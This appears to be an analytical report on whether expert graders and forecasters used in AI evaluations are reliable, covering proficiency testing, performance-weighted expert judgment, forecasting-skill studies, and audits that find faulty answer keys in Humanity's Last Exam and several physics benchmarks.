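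An earlier review by Haber and Haber (2003), which Forrester summarises, put the error rate at 14% for examiners who worked alone and 2% for those who worked in groups. If two examiners made mistakes independently and an error got through only when both made it, the rate would fall to about 2% (0.14 × 0.14). Adding a second independent examiner could therefore reduce errors more than choosing a better-qualified first one. Haber and Haber also thought the profession's own proficiency and certification tests lacked validity, and passing a poor test can be as falsely reassuring as holding a diploma.

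High error rates among examiners show that training and courtroom experience do not guarantee accuracy, and nobody could have known those rates without testing. The training may still have helped, since untrained people might have done much worse.

Garrett and Mitchell conclude from this that judges should demand proof of proficiency before they allow testimony from "black-box" experts, who reach their conclusions by subjective judgment. Nobody can inspect these experts' reasoning step by step, so Garrett and Mitchell regard proficiency testing as the only objective way to assess their reliability. They argue that any expert whose opinions could be false can take a proficiency test. A court that accepts someone as an expert presumes that the person can do something other people cannot, but many expert witnesses have no data to show that they can. Judges usually accept credentials instead,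 and often refuse when one side asks to see an expert's test results or present them at trial.

Many graders in AI evaluations are black-box experts in this sense. When a biologist gives a plan 3 out of 10 for feasibility, readers usually see the number and perhaps a short explanation. Under Garrett and Mitchell's rule, a developer could not rely on that score until the biologist had shown they could tell workable plans from unworkable ones.

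Their argument applies only to opinions that could be proved false, such as a claim that a protocol will fail at the third step. It does not cover a rating of how much a model would help a hypothetical team of weapon makers, which could not be proved false.

### When experience builds skill

Experience makes some people, such as weather forecasters, very accurate. Larrick and Feiler also name bridge players and people who bet on horses, whose stated probabilities match the results almost perfectly. But clinical psychologists and political commentators predict only slightly better than novices.

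The first is good feedback. A weather forecaster predicts rain and finds out within a day whether it rained, and does this every day for years. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such settings "kind", and calls a setting "wicked" when feedback is late, ambiguous or misleading. An emergency room doctor sees how a patient responds in the first few hours but may never learn what happened afterwards, and if the patient recovers, later treatment may be the reason.

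The second condition is that the task must have regular patterns to learn. Years of practice do not help anyone predict a fair coin. Larrick and Feiler use stock analysts to show that a small change in a task can make it unpredictable. An analyst can learn to judge a company's worth from its earnings and its market, but learning to predict changes in its share price is extremely hard because the price already reflects what other analysts know.

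These conditions suggest which evaluators' experience is worth paying for. Programmers get quick, clear feedback when their code fails. Laboratory biologists also find out whether an experiment worked, although it may take weeks and the cause of a failure may remain unclear. Experience should therefore help both groups judge whether a model's code or protocol is sound. Nobody gets regular feedback on whether a model would let a group build a weapon, so someone who has rated that risk for ten years may be no better at it than when they started.

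Larrick and Feiler observe that managers see how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done. An evaluator that has always required its experts to have a doctorate may be satisfied with them but not know whether people without one would have done just as well.

High levels of skill usually take thousands of hours of practice, and people stop improving, even with good feedback, when their practice no longer challenges them. A grader who has marked 5,000 simple answers may therefore be badly prepared to grade subtle ones.

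Evaluators can be kinder to graders by telling them after each batch which planted errors they missed. They can also let graders compare their reasons, which helped within a couple of days in all of Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Answers that graders change after discussion are no longer independent, so the evaluator should keep the originals.

Extra guidance can make skilled people less accurate. In a study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainee doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they read a list of the visible symptoms before they saw a photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way. Everything on the list was true, but only some of it was relevant. A detailed rubric might similarly help an inexperienced grader and distract a specialist. An evaluator could test this by having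 both grade answers of known quality with and without the rubric.

### Specialists' forecasts about AI

AI progress is hard for anyone to learn from experience because the models change every few months. In a survey published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology with 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One of the questions asked when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test, and the typical forecast in both groups was 2030 or later. Within months, tests run with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had probably already done so.

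Neither knowledge of biology nor a good forecasting record prevented that mistake. One question cannot show which group is better. The participants' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic are even harder to score because such events are rare.

In an earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

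People can also misjudge how much AI helps with their own work. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside specialists in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

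These programmers knew their projects extremely well, so lack of expertise in the subject does not explain the error. They had probably never had useful feedback on this question, because a programmer who finishes a task with AI does not see how long the same task would have taken without it.

Anthropic's graders faced the same difficulty when they estimated how long work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken without it. The programmers in METR's study got even the direction of the effect wrong, although they were judging their own work.

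The slowdown found earlier is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because programmers had held back some tasks from the experiment. A programmer who felt 20% faster in both trials would have been badly wrong in the first and perhaps about right in the second, without having become any better at judging.

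## Whether test scores predict accuracy on new questions

A test of experts is useful only if those who score well on it also do better than their colleagues on new questions. They may not, because part of any gap between two experts' scores is luck.

Much of the evidence comes from Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. Researchers can seldom check directly who was right about the target questions, so they hold back some of the calibration questions and test the weights on those instead.

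### Scoring experts on held-out questions

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They compared performance weighting with equal weighting, which gives every expert's probabilities the same influence. They scored each method by treating the panel's combined answer as a single expert's and multiplying its statistical accuracy by its information score.

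Performance weighting won in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke judged it on the same questions used to set the weights. This comparison is biased in its favour, because giving more weight to the people who did best on ten questions will usually produce a combination that does well on those ten.

Cross-validation removes that advantage. With ten calibration questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight and scores the result on the other two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 possible pairs of held-out questions and averages the scores.

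| Share of questions used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting won | Typical score relative to equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 times |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 times |
| 100%, with none held out | 32 of 33 | 3.36 times |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen about one time in 1,000. The advantage is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the original scores suggest.

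The advantage of performance weighting also comes entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss, given how widely accuracy scores vary within a panel. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might still prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting produces.

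Performance weighting sometimes did well on the original questions but poorly on new ones. In a study of surgical procedures, it scored 1.7 times as high as equal weighting on the original questions but less than half as high on held-out ones. In a study of biological agents, it scored twice as high as equal weighting on held-out questions. Performance weighting tended to help more when the panel's best expert was accurate, which makes sense because it relies on the skill already on the panel.

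### What "58% closer to the truth" means

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the analysis to 49 studies with 516 experts. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting on held-out questions in 42 of the studies, but its average accuracy score was again lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54.

They also report that performance weighting brought single best guesses 58% closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' median estimates. The weighted guess was the median of the experts' performance-weighted combined probability distribution. The plain average's errors were typically 1.58 times as large, so the 58% figure means that weighting made errors about 36% smaller. Applying the weights directly to the experts' median estimates brought guesses 43% closer by the same measure, which means errors were about 30% smaller.

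The baseline was also weak. Cooke and colleagues found that giving everyone equal weight but combining their full distributions before taking the median was 29% better than the baseline. Compared with that method, performance weighting reduced errors by only about 18% (1.29/1.58 is 0.82). Cooke and colleagues describe no held-out questions for these figures, so the 18% may also be too high.

Another test in the same paper gives better evidence that some experts are more skilled than others. For each calibration question, a computer shuffled the answers among the panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce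 that result in two or three studies.

So luck is a poor general explanation for the differences between experts. But the shuffling test covers one set of questions in each study, so it cannot show that an expert's advantage extends to a different subject.

### Disputes over the validation

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weighting works on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the result on the removed question. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40.

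Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and illustrates this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. They did equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The combined forecast is then 68% for heads, which leaves 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who did worse on the removed toss.

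This is an extreme case because, with an even split, every removed toss counts against the method. Removing two tosses at a time reduces the problem, since 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain one head and one tail and leave the weights equal. So by Cooke's own argument, holding out 20% of the questions is a fairer test.

But the choice of 20% also helps the case for performance weighting. An older measure, which averages over all the ways of dividing the questions, gives performance weighting 23 wins out of 33 instead of 26, a result that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Colson and Cooke have a good reason for preferring the 80/20 split, because it produces weights more like those a real study would use. Performance weighting comes out ahead on both measures, but the evidence is stronger with the 80/20 split.

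Critics can also object that these comparisons use the same kind of score that sets the weights. Clemen suggested measuring how close each method's middle estimate comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues in which performance weighting came closer in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. A computer generated those predictions by dividing the same 62 studies' questions in every possible way, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million separate predictions would be. Performance weighting still did well on this measure, which it was not designed to optimize.

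The research groups' programs sometimes produced different results for the same studies. Cooke, who helped invent the method, also co-wrote both of the main papers defending it. A new analysis by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

Hemming and colleagues (2020), working in ecology, were more cautious. They added performance weights to the IDEA protocol and found that the weights could improve a group's judgments, but that nobody could count on this in advance. They thought calibration questions were most useful for checking whether the final combination of judgments, weighted or equal, represented the uncertainty well. Colson and Cooke partly agree, and think equal weights might be justified if performance weighting outperforms equal weighting on a study's original questions but not on held-out ones.

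### Whether forecasting skill lasts

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence over longer periods. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events for a US intelligence research agency. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that superforecasters stayed ahead of other participants for three years. If they had only been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average in their second year.

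Skill may not explain all of the superforecasters' lead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers put them on teams together, so they also had unusually good teammates.

Schuler and colleagues analysed data from 9,694 of the project's forecasters on 498 questions. Personality and thinking style explained very little of the differences in accuracy between people, and they conclude that a person's past accuracy is the best available guide to their future accuracy.

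It is less clear whether training helps, but *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the project's training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters in each year. The online modules taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, combine polls or models, and avoid overconfidence.

Schuler and colleagues also found a small benefit when they used the ordinary Brier score, but none when they used scores that account for timing. The ordinary score starts counting only when a person makes a first forecast, so people can improve it by waiting until the answer becomes more obvious. Training takes time, and Schuler and colleagues suggest it may have delayed some forecasts.

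This problem with the ordinary score matters less to evaluators, because they usually ask all their experts to judge the same material at about the same time. A short course may be worth trying, especially if the evaluator tests people on new questions before and after it.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

A forecasting record takes a long time to build. In a blog post also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project writes that it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and that the project needed nine months to collect enough forecasts.

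*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour alternative that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters did not score in the top quarter, so an employer who hired only from that group would have rejected them. The forecasting questions also take a month or more to resolve, according to the blogger, so the results are not available within the hour.

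The reasoning tasks can be scored immediately. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested 170 people on them, and later another 1,194. Some tasks involved continuing a series of numbers or updating a probability after new evidence. Others tested for "denominator neglect", the tendency to think, for example, that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10. Scores correlated at about 0.7 with forecasting accuracy in both groups.

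A short test provided most of that information. In the smaller group, scores on the full set of tasks, which took about 103 minutes, had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, compared with 0.61 for a selection that took about 17 minutes. Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive version, which chooses each task according to how the person has done so far, and found that the last 30 minutes of testing added almost no information.

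These results may not carry over to panels of specialists. Merkle and colleagues found that the tasks were more informative about weak forecasters than about strong ones. They recruited the smaller group on Facebook, and virologists with doctorates probably differ much less from one another in basic reasoning than members of the public do. If the virologists' scores varied half as much as the public's, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41 under the range-restriction formula. Given two virologists, the one with the higher score would then be the better forecaster about 63% of the time, compared with 73% for two members of the public.

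*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, used some rounds of forecasts to predict people's accuracy in other rounds, which is a proper test on new questions. But every question asked people to predict a published series of figures, such as the annual change in US food prices. Someone could be very good at this and still fail to notice a missing step in a laboratory protocol.

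### How many questions it takes

For an expert who is right 75% of the time, the standard error on a 25-question test is √(0.75 × 0.25/25), or about 9 percentage points. This expert would usually score between 60% and 88%.

Comparing two experts takes far more questions. Suppose one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, and each answers a separate set. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

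*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/0.1²

which is about 290 questions per person. Very few specialists would sit through that.

Giving both experts the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because neither can get an easier test by luck. If 65% of the questions are answered correctly by both experts, 15% by only the stronger one and 5% by only the weaker one, the tester needs about 150 questions. The reduction depends on the experts finding the same questions hard, so sharing questions doesn't help if their mistakes are unrelated.

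Asking for numerical answers can also help, because the tester can record how far off each answer was instead of marking it right or wrong. Suppose the size of each expert's errors, on a suitable scale, follows a bell curve, and an answer counts as right if it is close enough. Recording the size of the errors would then reduce the number of questions needed from 290 to about 156. If the experts also answered the same questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 78 would be enough.

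The third way to save questions is to pool results. If a group of experts averages 75% and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, most of the variation in their scores on a 25-question test is luck. The best estimate of true accuracy for someone who scores 90% is about 79% on that test, compared with about 84% on a 100-question test. An evaluator who kept records could reach 300 questions by giving an expert 25 hidden test items on each of 12 projects.

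Colson and Cooke also used pooling to draw conclusions from such short tests. With two held-out questions at a time, a single study provides little evidence, but 33 studies together can show whether a method tends to work. The pooled results cannot show that the weights in any one study are right. Cooke and colleagues illustrate this with a study of melting ice sheets that had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. They calculated the experts' weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

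An evaluator with 10 or 15 test questions should therefore be wary of giving one expert all the weight. It is safer to exclude only the experts who are badly overconfident and weight the rest equally.

### Grading decisions and rare catastrophes

In AI evaluation, test scores seem most likely to predict accuracy on new questions when the task is grading. The test and the job can have the same format, and a grader may mark hundreds of answers, so evaluators can include many hidden items. They could also check whether the scores are predictive by splitting each grader's hidden items into two halves and seeing whether the graders who did best on the first half also did best on the second.

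A good result would show only that graders who find planted errors keep finding them. Real errors may be subtler, and each new model may make different ones. Evaluators could learn more by collecting mistakes that surfaced after grading and checking whether the graders with the best test scores had caught more of them.

Forecasts of catastrophes are much harder to check. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a certain kind of AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that 100 years will pass without an attack. It would take about 300 such years to reject the 1% estimate at the usual 5% significance level.

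Testers have to use more ordinary questions instead, and nobody knows how well skill on them carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question. The institute hopes to learn more as questions about 2030 resolve. That includes whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks, though such a difference would not prove their views correct.

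Calibration questions can identify a risk judge whose 90% ranges regularly miss the true answer on ordinary questions about laboratory work or cyberattacks. A developer would have little reason to trust that person's claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible. But a good score on the same questions is much weaker evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

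## What checks of expert-made AI evaluations have found

Evaluators who cannot test an expert can still check the expert's work. Test questions stay on record, so anyone with enough knowledge and time can work through them again. Since 2025, several teams have rechecked well-known tests of AI models and found faults in 13% to 60% of the questions, depending on the test and on what they counted as a fault.

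Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, has received the most scrutiny. Its history shows why a high error rate is poor evidence that the question writers were incompetent.

### How experts wrote and reviewed Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. The paper describes a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

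The organisers tested each question on leading models before human review and rejected those the models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored those questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review picked the final set. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of the contributor's explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

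Five minutes is enough to judge whether a question is clear and in the right field, but seldom enough to solve a problem that the best models have just failed.

Testing the questions on models first was a sensible way to find hard ones, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question gets through, while most sound questions are filtered out because the models answer them. In the published figures, about 18.6% of attempts got past the models (13,000 out of 70,000). If 5% of all drafts had a wrong key, and the models never matched one, wrong keys would make up 27% of the questions that got through (0.05/0.186), and contributors would seem much less accurate than they were.

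The real share could be higher or lower. Nobody knows how many drafts had wrong answer keys, many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, and reviewers later removed some of the faults. But any test that keeps only the questions models miss will have this problem, and it gets worse as models improve because fewer sound questions are kept.

The prizes added to the problem because contributors earned nothing for questions the models solved, and it is often easier to make a question more obscure or confusing than to make it deeper.

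### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published a check of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used human experts and its own research tools, and found that 29 ± 3.7% of the questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The key gave oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published figures for the Earth's noble gases. It thought the reward for writing questions that models got wrong had produced trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's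 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also noted that experts had spent only a few minutes on each question.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of its public questions overall. After FutureHouse criticized the exam, they reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. That figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

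The share of questions flagged as faulty can depend heavily on how many reviewers must object, even when the questions and reviewers stay the same. In a hypothetical set where 15% of the questions are faulty, two reviewers each independently object to 80% of the faulty questions and 10% of the sound ones. They would overestimate the faulty share at 31% if one objection were enough to flag a question, and underestimate it at 10% if both had to object.

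The stricter rule accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The other 4 points are about as large as FutureHouse's margin of error. The two teams also checked different sets of questions and measured slightly different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research, which can be wrong or out of date, while the makers counted disagreements between experts, in which the dissenting expert may be the one who is wrong.

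Phan and colleagues defend their 18% disagreement rate as similar to the rates on other tests of this difficulty, and point out that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. This is a fair defence of the question writers, but it doesn't show that the questions are sound. The exam's instructions required a single, objectively correct answer, and a question on which competent doctors disagree may not have one. Because the exam's makers had an obvious interest in a low figure, their 18% is good evidence that the problem is real.

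### HLE-Verified and HLE-Diamond

Researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and labelled the other 689 uncertain (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*).

Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. AI models then attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to keep it unchanged. When a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them. They corrected questions only in fields where experts can settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry.

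The 73% figure can include questions whose original answers were correct. The team kept a question unchanged only if it saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and 10 of its 19 categories of defect concern the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. It labelled a question "uncertain" when it could not settle whether the question was valid, sometimes because its experts disagreed or lacked the right specialist knowledge.

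The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions had serious faults. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the exam (7/30 is 23% and 10/40 is 25%). The makers' stricter rule gave a figure close to this, 25%, although they checked only biology, chemistry and health questions.

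Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, which is one reason for caution. Human experts made the final decisions, but some corrections may still have changed the answer key to match answers that models tend to give. That would raise the models' scores whether or not those answers were right.

HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, replaced the original with it in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new set. Any faults left in the questions could account for part of the missing 32%, with the rest reflecting the model's weaknesses. Refining a test can also make it easier, because curators who drop every question on which strong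 models' answers contradict the key will lose some of the hardest sound questions along with the faulty ones.

### What wrong answer keys do to scores

A model that always answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so it would score about 85% at the makers' overall error rate of 15.4% and about 71% at FutureHouse's 29%.

For a model that makes mistakes, the score is

*S* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

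where *a* is the model's accuracy on questions with correct keys and *m* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. On difficult questions with short written answers, *m* is usually small, because there are many ways to be wrong. A model that scores 60% on a test with a quarter of its keys wrong therefore has a true accuracy of about 80% (0.60/0.75). If it matches one faulty key in ten, its true accuracy is about 77%.

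Faulty answer keys can also put models in the wrong order. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 60%. A weaker model that answers 75% of the sound questions correctly but matches 30% of the wrong keys, because it learned the same misconceptions as the question writers, scores 64%.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, errors in the answer key usually make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% or higher. If a quarter of the answers in the key are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 75%, so the safeguards will never take effect.

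Faulty answer keys distort comparisons with a human baseline somewhat less, because they also lower the experts' scores. If the model is right on 80% of the sound questions and the experts on 40%, their measured scores will be about 60% and 30%. The model still scores twice as high, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 30. The comparison is less reliable if the experts share the question writers' mistakes, because they will then get credit for some wrong answers.

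### Re-grading the physics tests

The most detailed check of this kind is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026). Physics faculty and graduate researchers examined six tests on which models had seemed to struggle, and decided whether each apparent mistake was the fault of the question or answer key, the grading program, or the model.

On four of the tests, the reviewers checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. On the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked every question they took on, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. The last two columns of the table give the model's average score over repeated attempts.

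| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grading error | Model error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
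| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, has 230 questions, 202 of them text-only. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each text-only question and got 98 wrong every time. The auditors traced 86 of those failures to faults in the question or answer key. That is 88% of the failures and 43% of the text-only questions. The 43% figure is the better estimate of how common faults are, though it may be too low because nobody checked the 104 questions where the model's answer was marked correct.

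The model's score on HLE-Physics rose because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions, which they judged faulty. The average number of accepted answers fell slightly, from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. Removing any 86 questions that a model fails will raise its score, so the 78.7% is only as reliable as the auditors' judgment that those questions were faulty.

Results from other developers' models give that judgment some support. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not used to choose which questions to audit, yet its score rose from 41.0% to 64.9% after 86 questions were removed. Its number of accepted answers fell only from about 83 to 75, so it had matched the answer key on roughly 8 of the removed questions, compared with about two thirds of those that remained. Wrong answer keys would likely produce this pattern, but very hard questions could produce a similar one.

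The results for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed-matter theory, are more convincing because the auditors repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and removed only one. The scores before and after the audit therefore cover nearly the same questions. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also rose, from 53.5% to 85.2%.

Not all of the 30 faults were wrong answers, however. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 30 accepted answers before the repairs, when only 20 questions were free of faults, so it must have matched the key on roughly 10 or more faulty ones. Many of the repairs added a missing assumption, which a knowledgeable reader could sometimes guess.

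CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, is the hardest case to interpret. Its official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own for the 56 challenges they reviewed. Before they changed any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers, compared with 32.3% under the original grading of all 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to grading. Outsiders cannot check this without the official answers. The auditors were also allowed to use AI tools, which might have led some of them to the same mistakes as the model.

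There is some independent support. Anthropic had its own experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. CritPt's own team has since revised the test, and Artificial Analysis now uses a hard subset of the new version.

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the lost marks came from grading programs that failed to recognise correct answers written in a different form, not from the experts who supplied the questions. In one problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the answer key gave the equal value √6*P*/18, but the program gave the model zero.

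### The same specialists with and without a chance to revise

Error rates in finished tests cannot show whether the experts lacked knowledge or worked under poor conditions. The *DeepFact* study of March 2026 gives better evidence because the same specialists worked in two different ways.

Huang and colleagues asked each specialist to propose six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI models wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three they felt most confident checking. The specialists then judged whether the evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open. Working alone, they were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims with known answers.

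The researchers then had the specialists review disagreements instead. An AI agent checked the same claims and had to supply evidence wherever it disagreed with the recorded verdict. The specialist compared the agent's case with the existing one and could change the verdict. After four rounds, with more capable agents each time, the verdicts were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims.

The specialists had the same degrees and publications throughout, so a lack of credentials cannot explain the low starting figure. Checking one claim in a research report can take hours, and the researchers sampled 40 claims from each report. A specialist doing this work may know the field well and still overlook the one paper that contradicts a claim.

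The specialists had a second look at the claims and also had evidence the agents found for them. Someone who accepted every challenge from a very accurate agent would score well with little judgment of their own. A comparison group that rechecked the claims for the same length of time without AI would show how much of the 30-point gain came from time alone. The specialists also reviewed only disagreements, so they would miss any error that the agent and the recorded verdict shared.

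Even so, the study suggests that evaluators could use scarce experts better by asking them to decide between two reasoned answers, and by keeping the answer key open to correction instead of treating one person's first attempt as final.

### Lack of skill and other explanations

Some faulty questions clearly came from people who knew their subject. One HLE-Physics question asks for a ratio between two quantities, each equal to 1 minus a cosine. The author derived the right formula but made an arithmetic slip in the last line, so the answer key gives −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A better-qualified author could easily have made the same slip. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. A reviewer could have noticed this within a minute without solving the problem, so short reviews do not fully explain why the error survived.

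Ambiguity often has a different cause. A CritPt challenge asked for the energy of a standard model of a magnetic material but did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. Someone who uses one convention every day may not think to mention it, so familiarity with a field could make such omissions more likely. Colleagues from a neighbouring field might be better at spotting them than another specialist.

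The effects of haste, prizes and the rule that models had to fail each question are harder to separate, because all three applied to Humanity's Last Exam at once. UGPhysics takes its questions from existing undergraduate exercises, and the auditors found 18 faulty ones in a sample of 100, compared with 43% on HLE-Physics. This fits the idea that selecting questions models miss also selects faulty ones. But undergraduate exercises are also easier to write correctly, and many have been used for years, so students and teachers have had time to find the mistakes.

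The exam's organisers could learn more from records they already hold. If they checked a random sample of the drafts that models answered correctly, they could estimate how often contributors' drafts contained mistakes before the selection. They could also compare the error rates of contributors with different qualifications. If professors' questions had as many faults as graduate students' in the same subject, that would be direct evidence against choosing question writers by seniority. To measure the effect of haste, they could give reviewers an hour per question for some questions and five minutes for others.

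### Whether the auditors were competent

An audit replaces the judgment of one group of experts with that of another. The second group can concentrate on suspicious questions and see both the author's reasoning and a model's, but it can also be wrong. Its qualifications are no better evidence of accuracy than the original experts' were.

Ansari and colleagues matched auditors to questions by subfield but do not report testing them on questions with known faults. On the four tests where auditors reviewed only failures, the auditors were physics PhD students. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and chose the same explanation for 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. The remaining 54 answers had only one reviewer.

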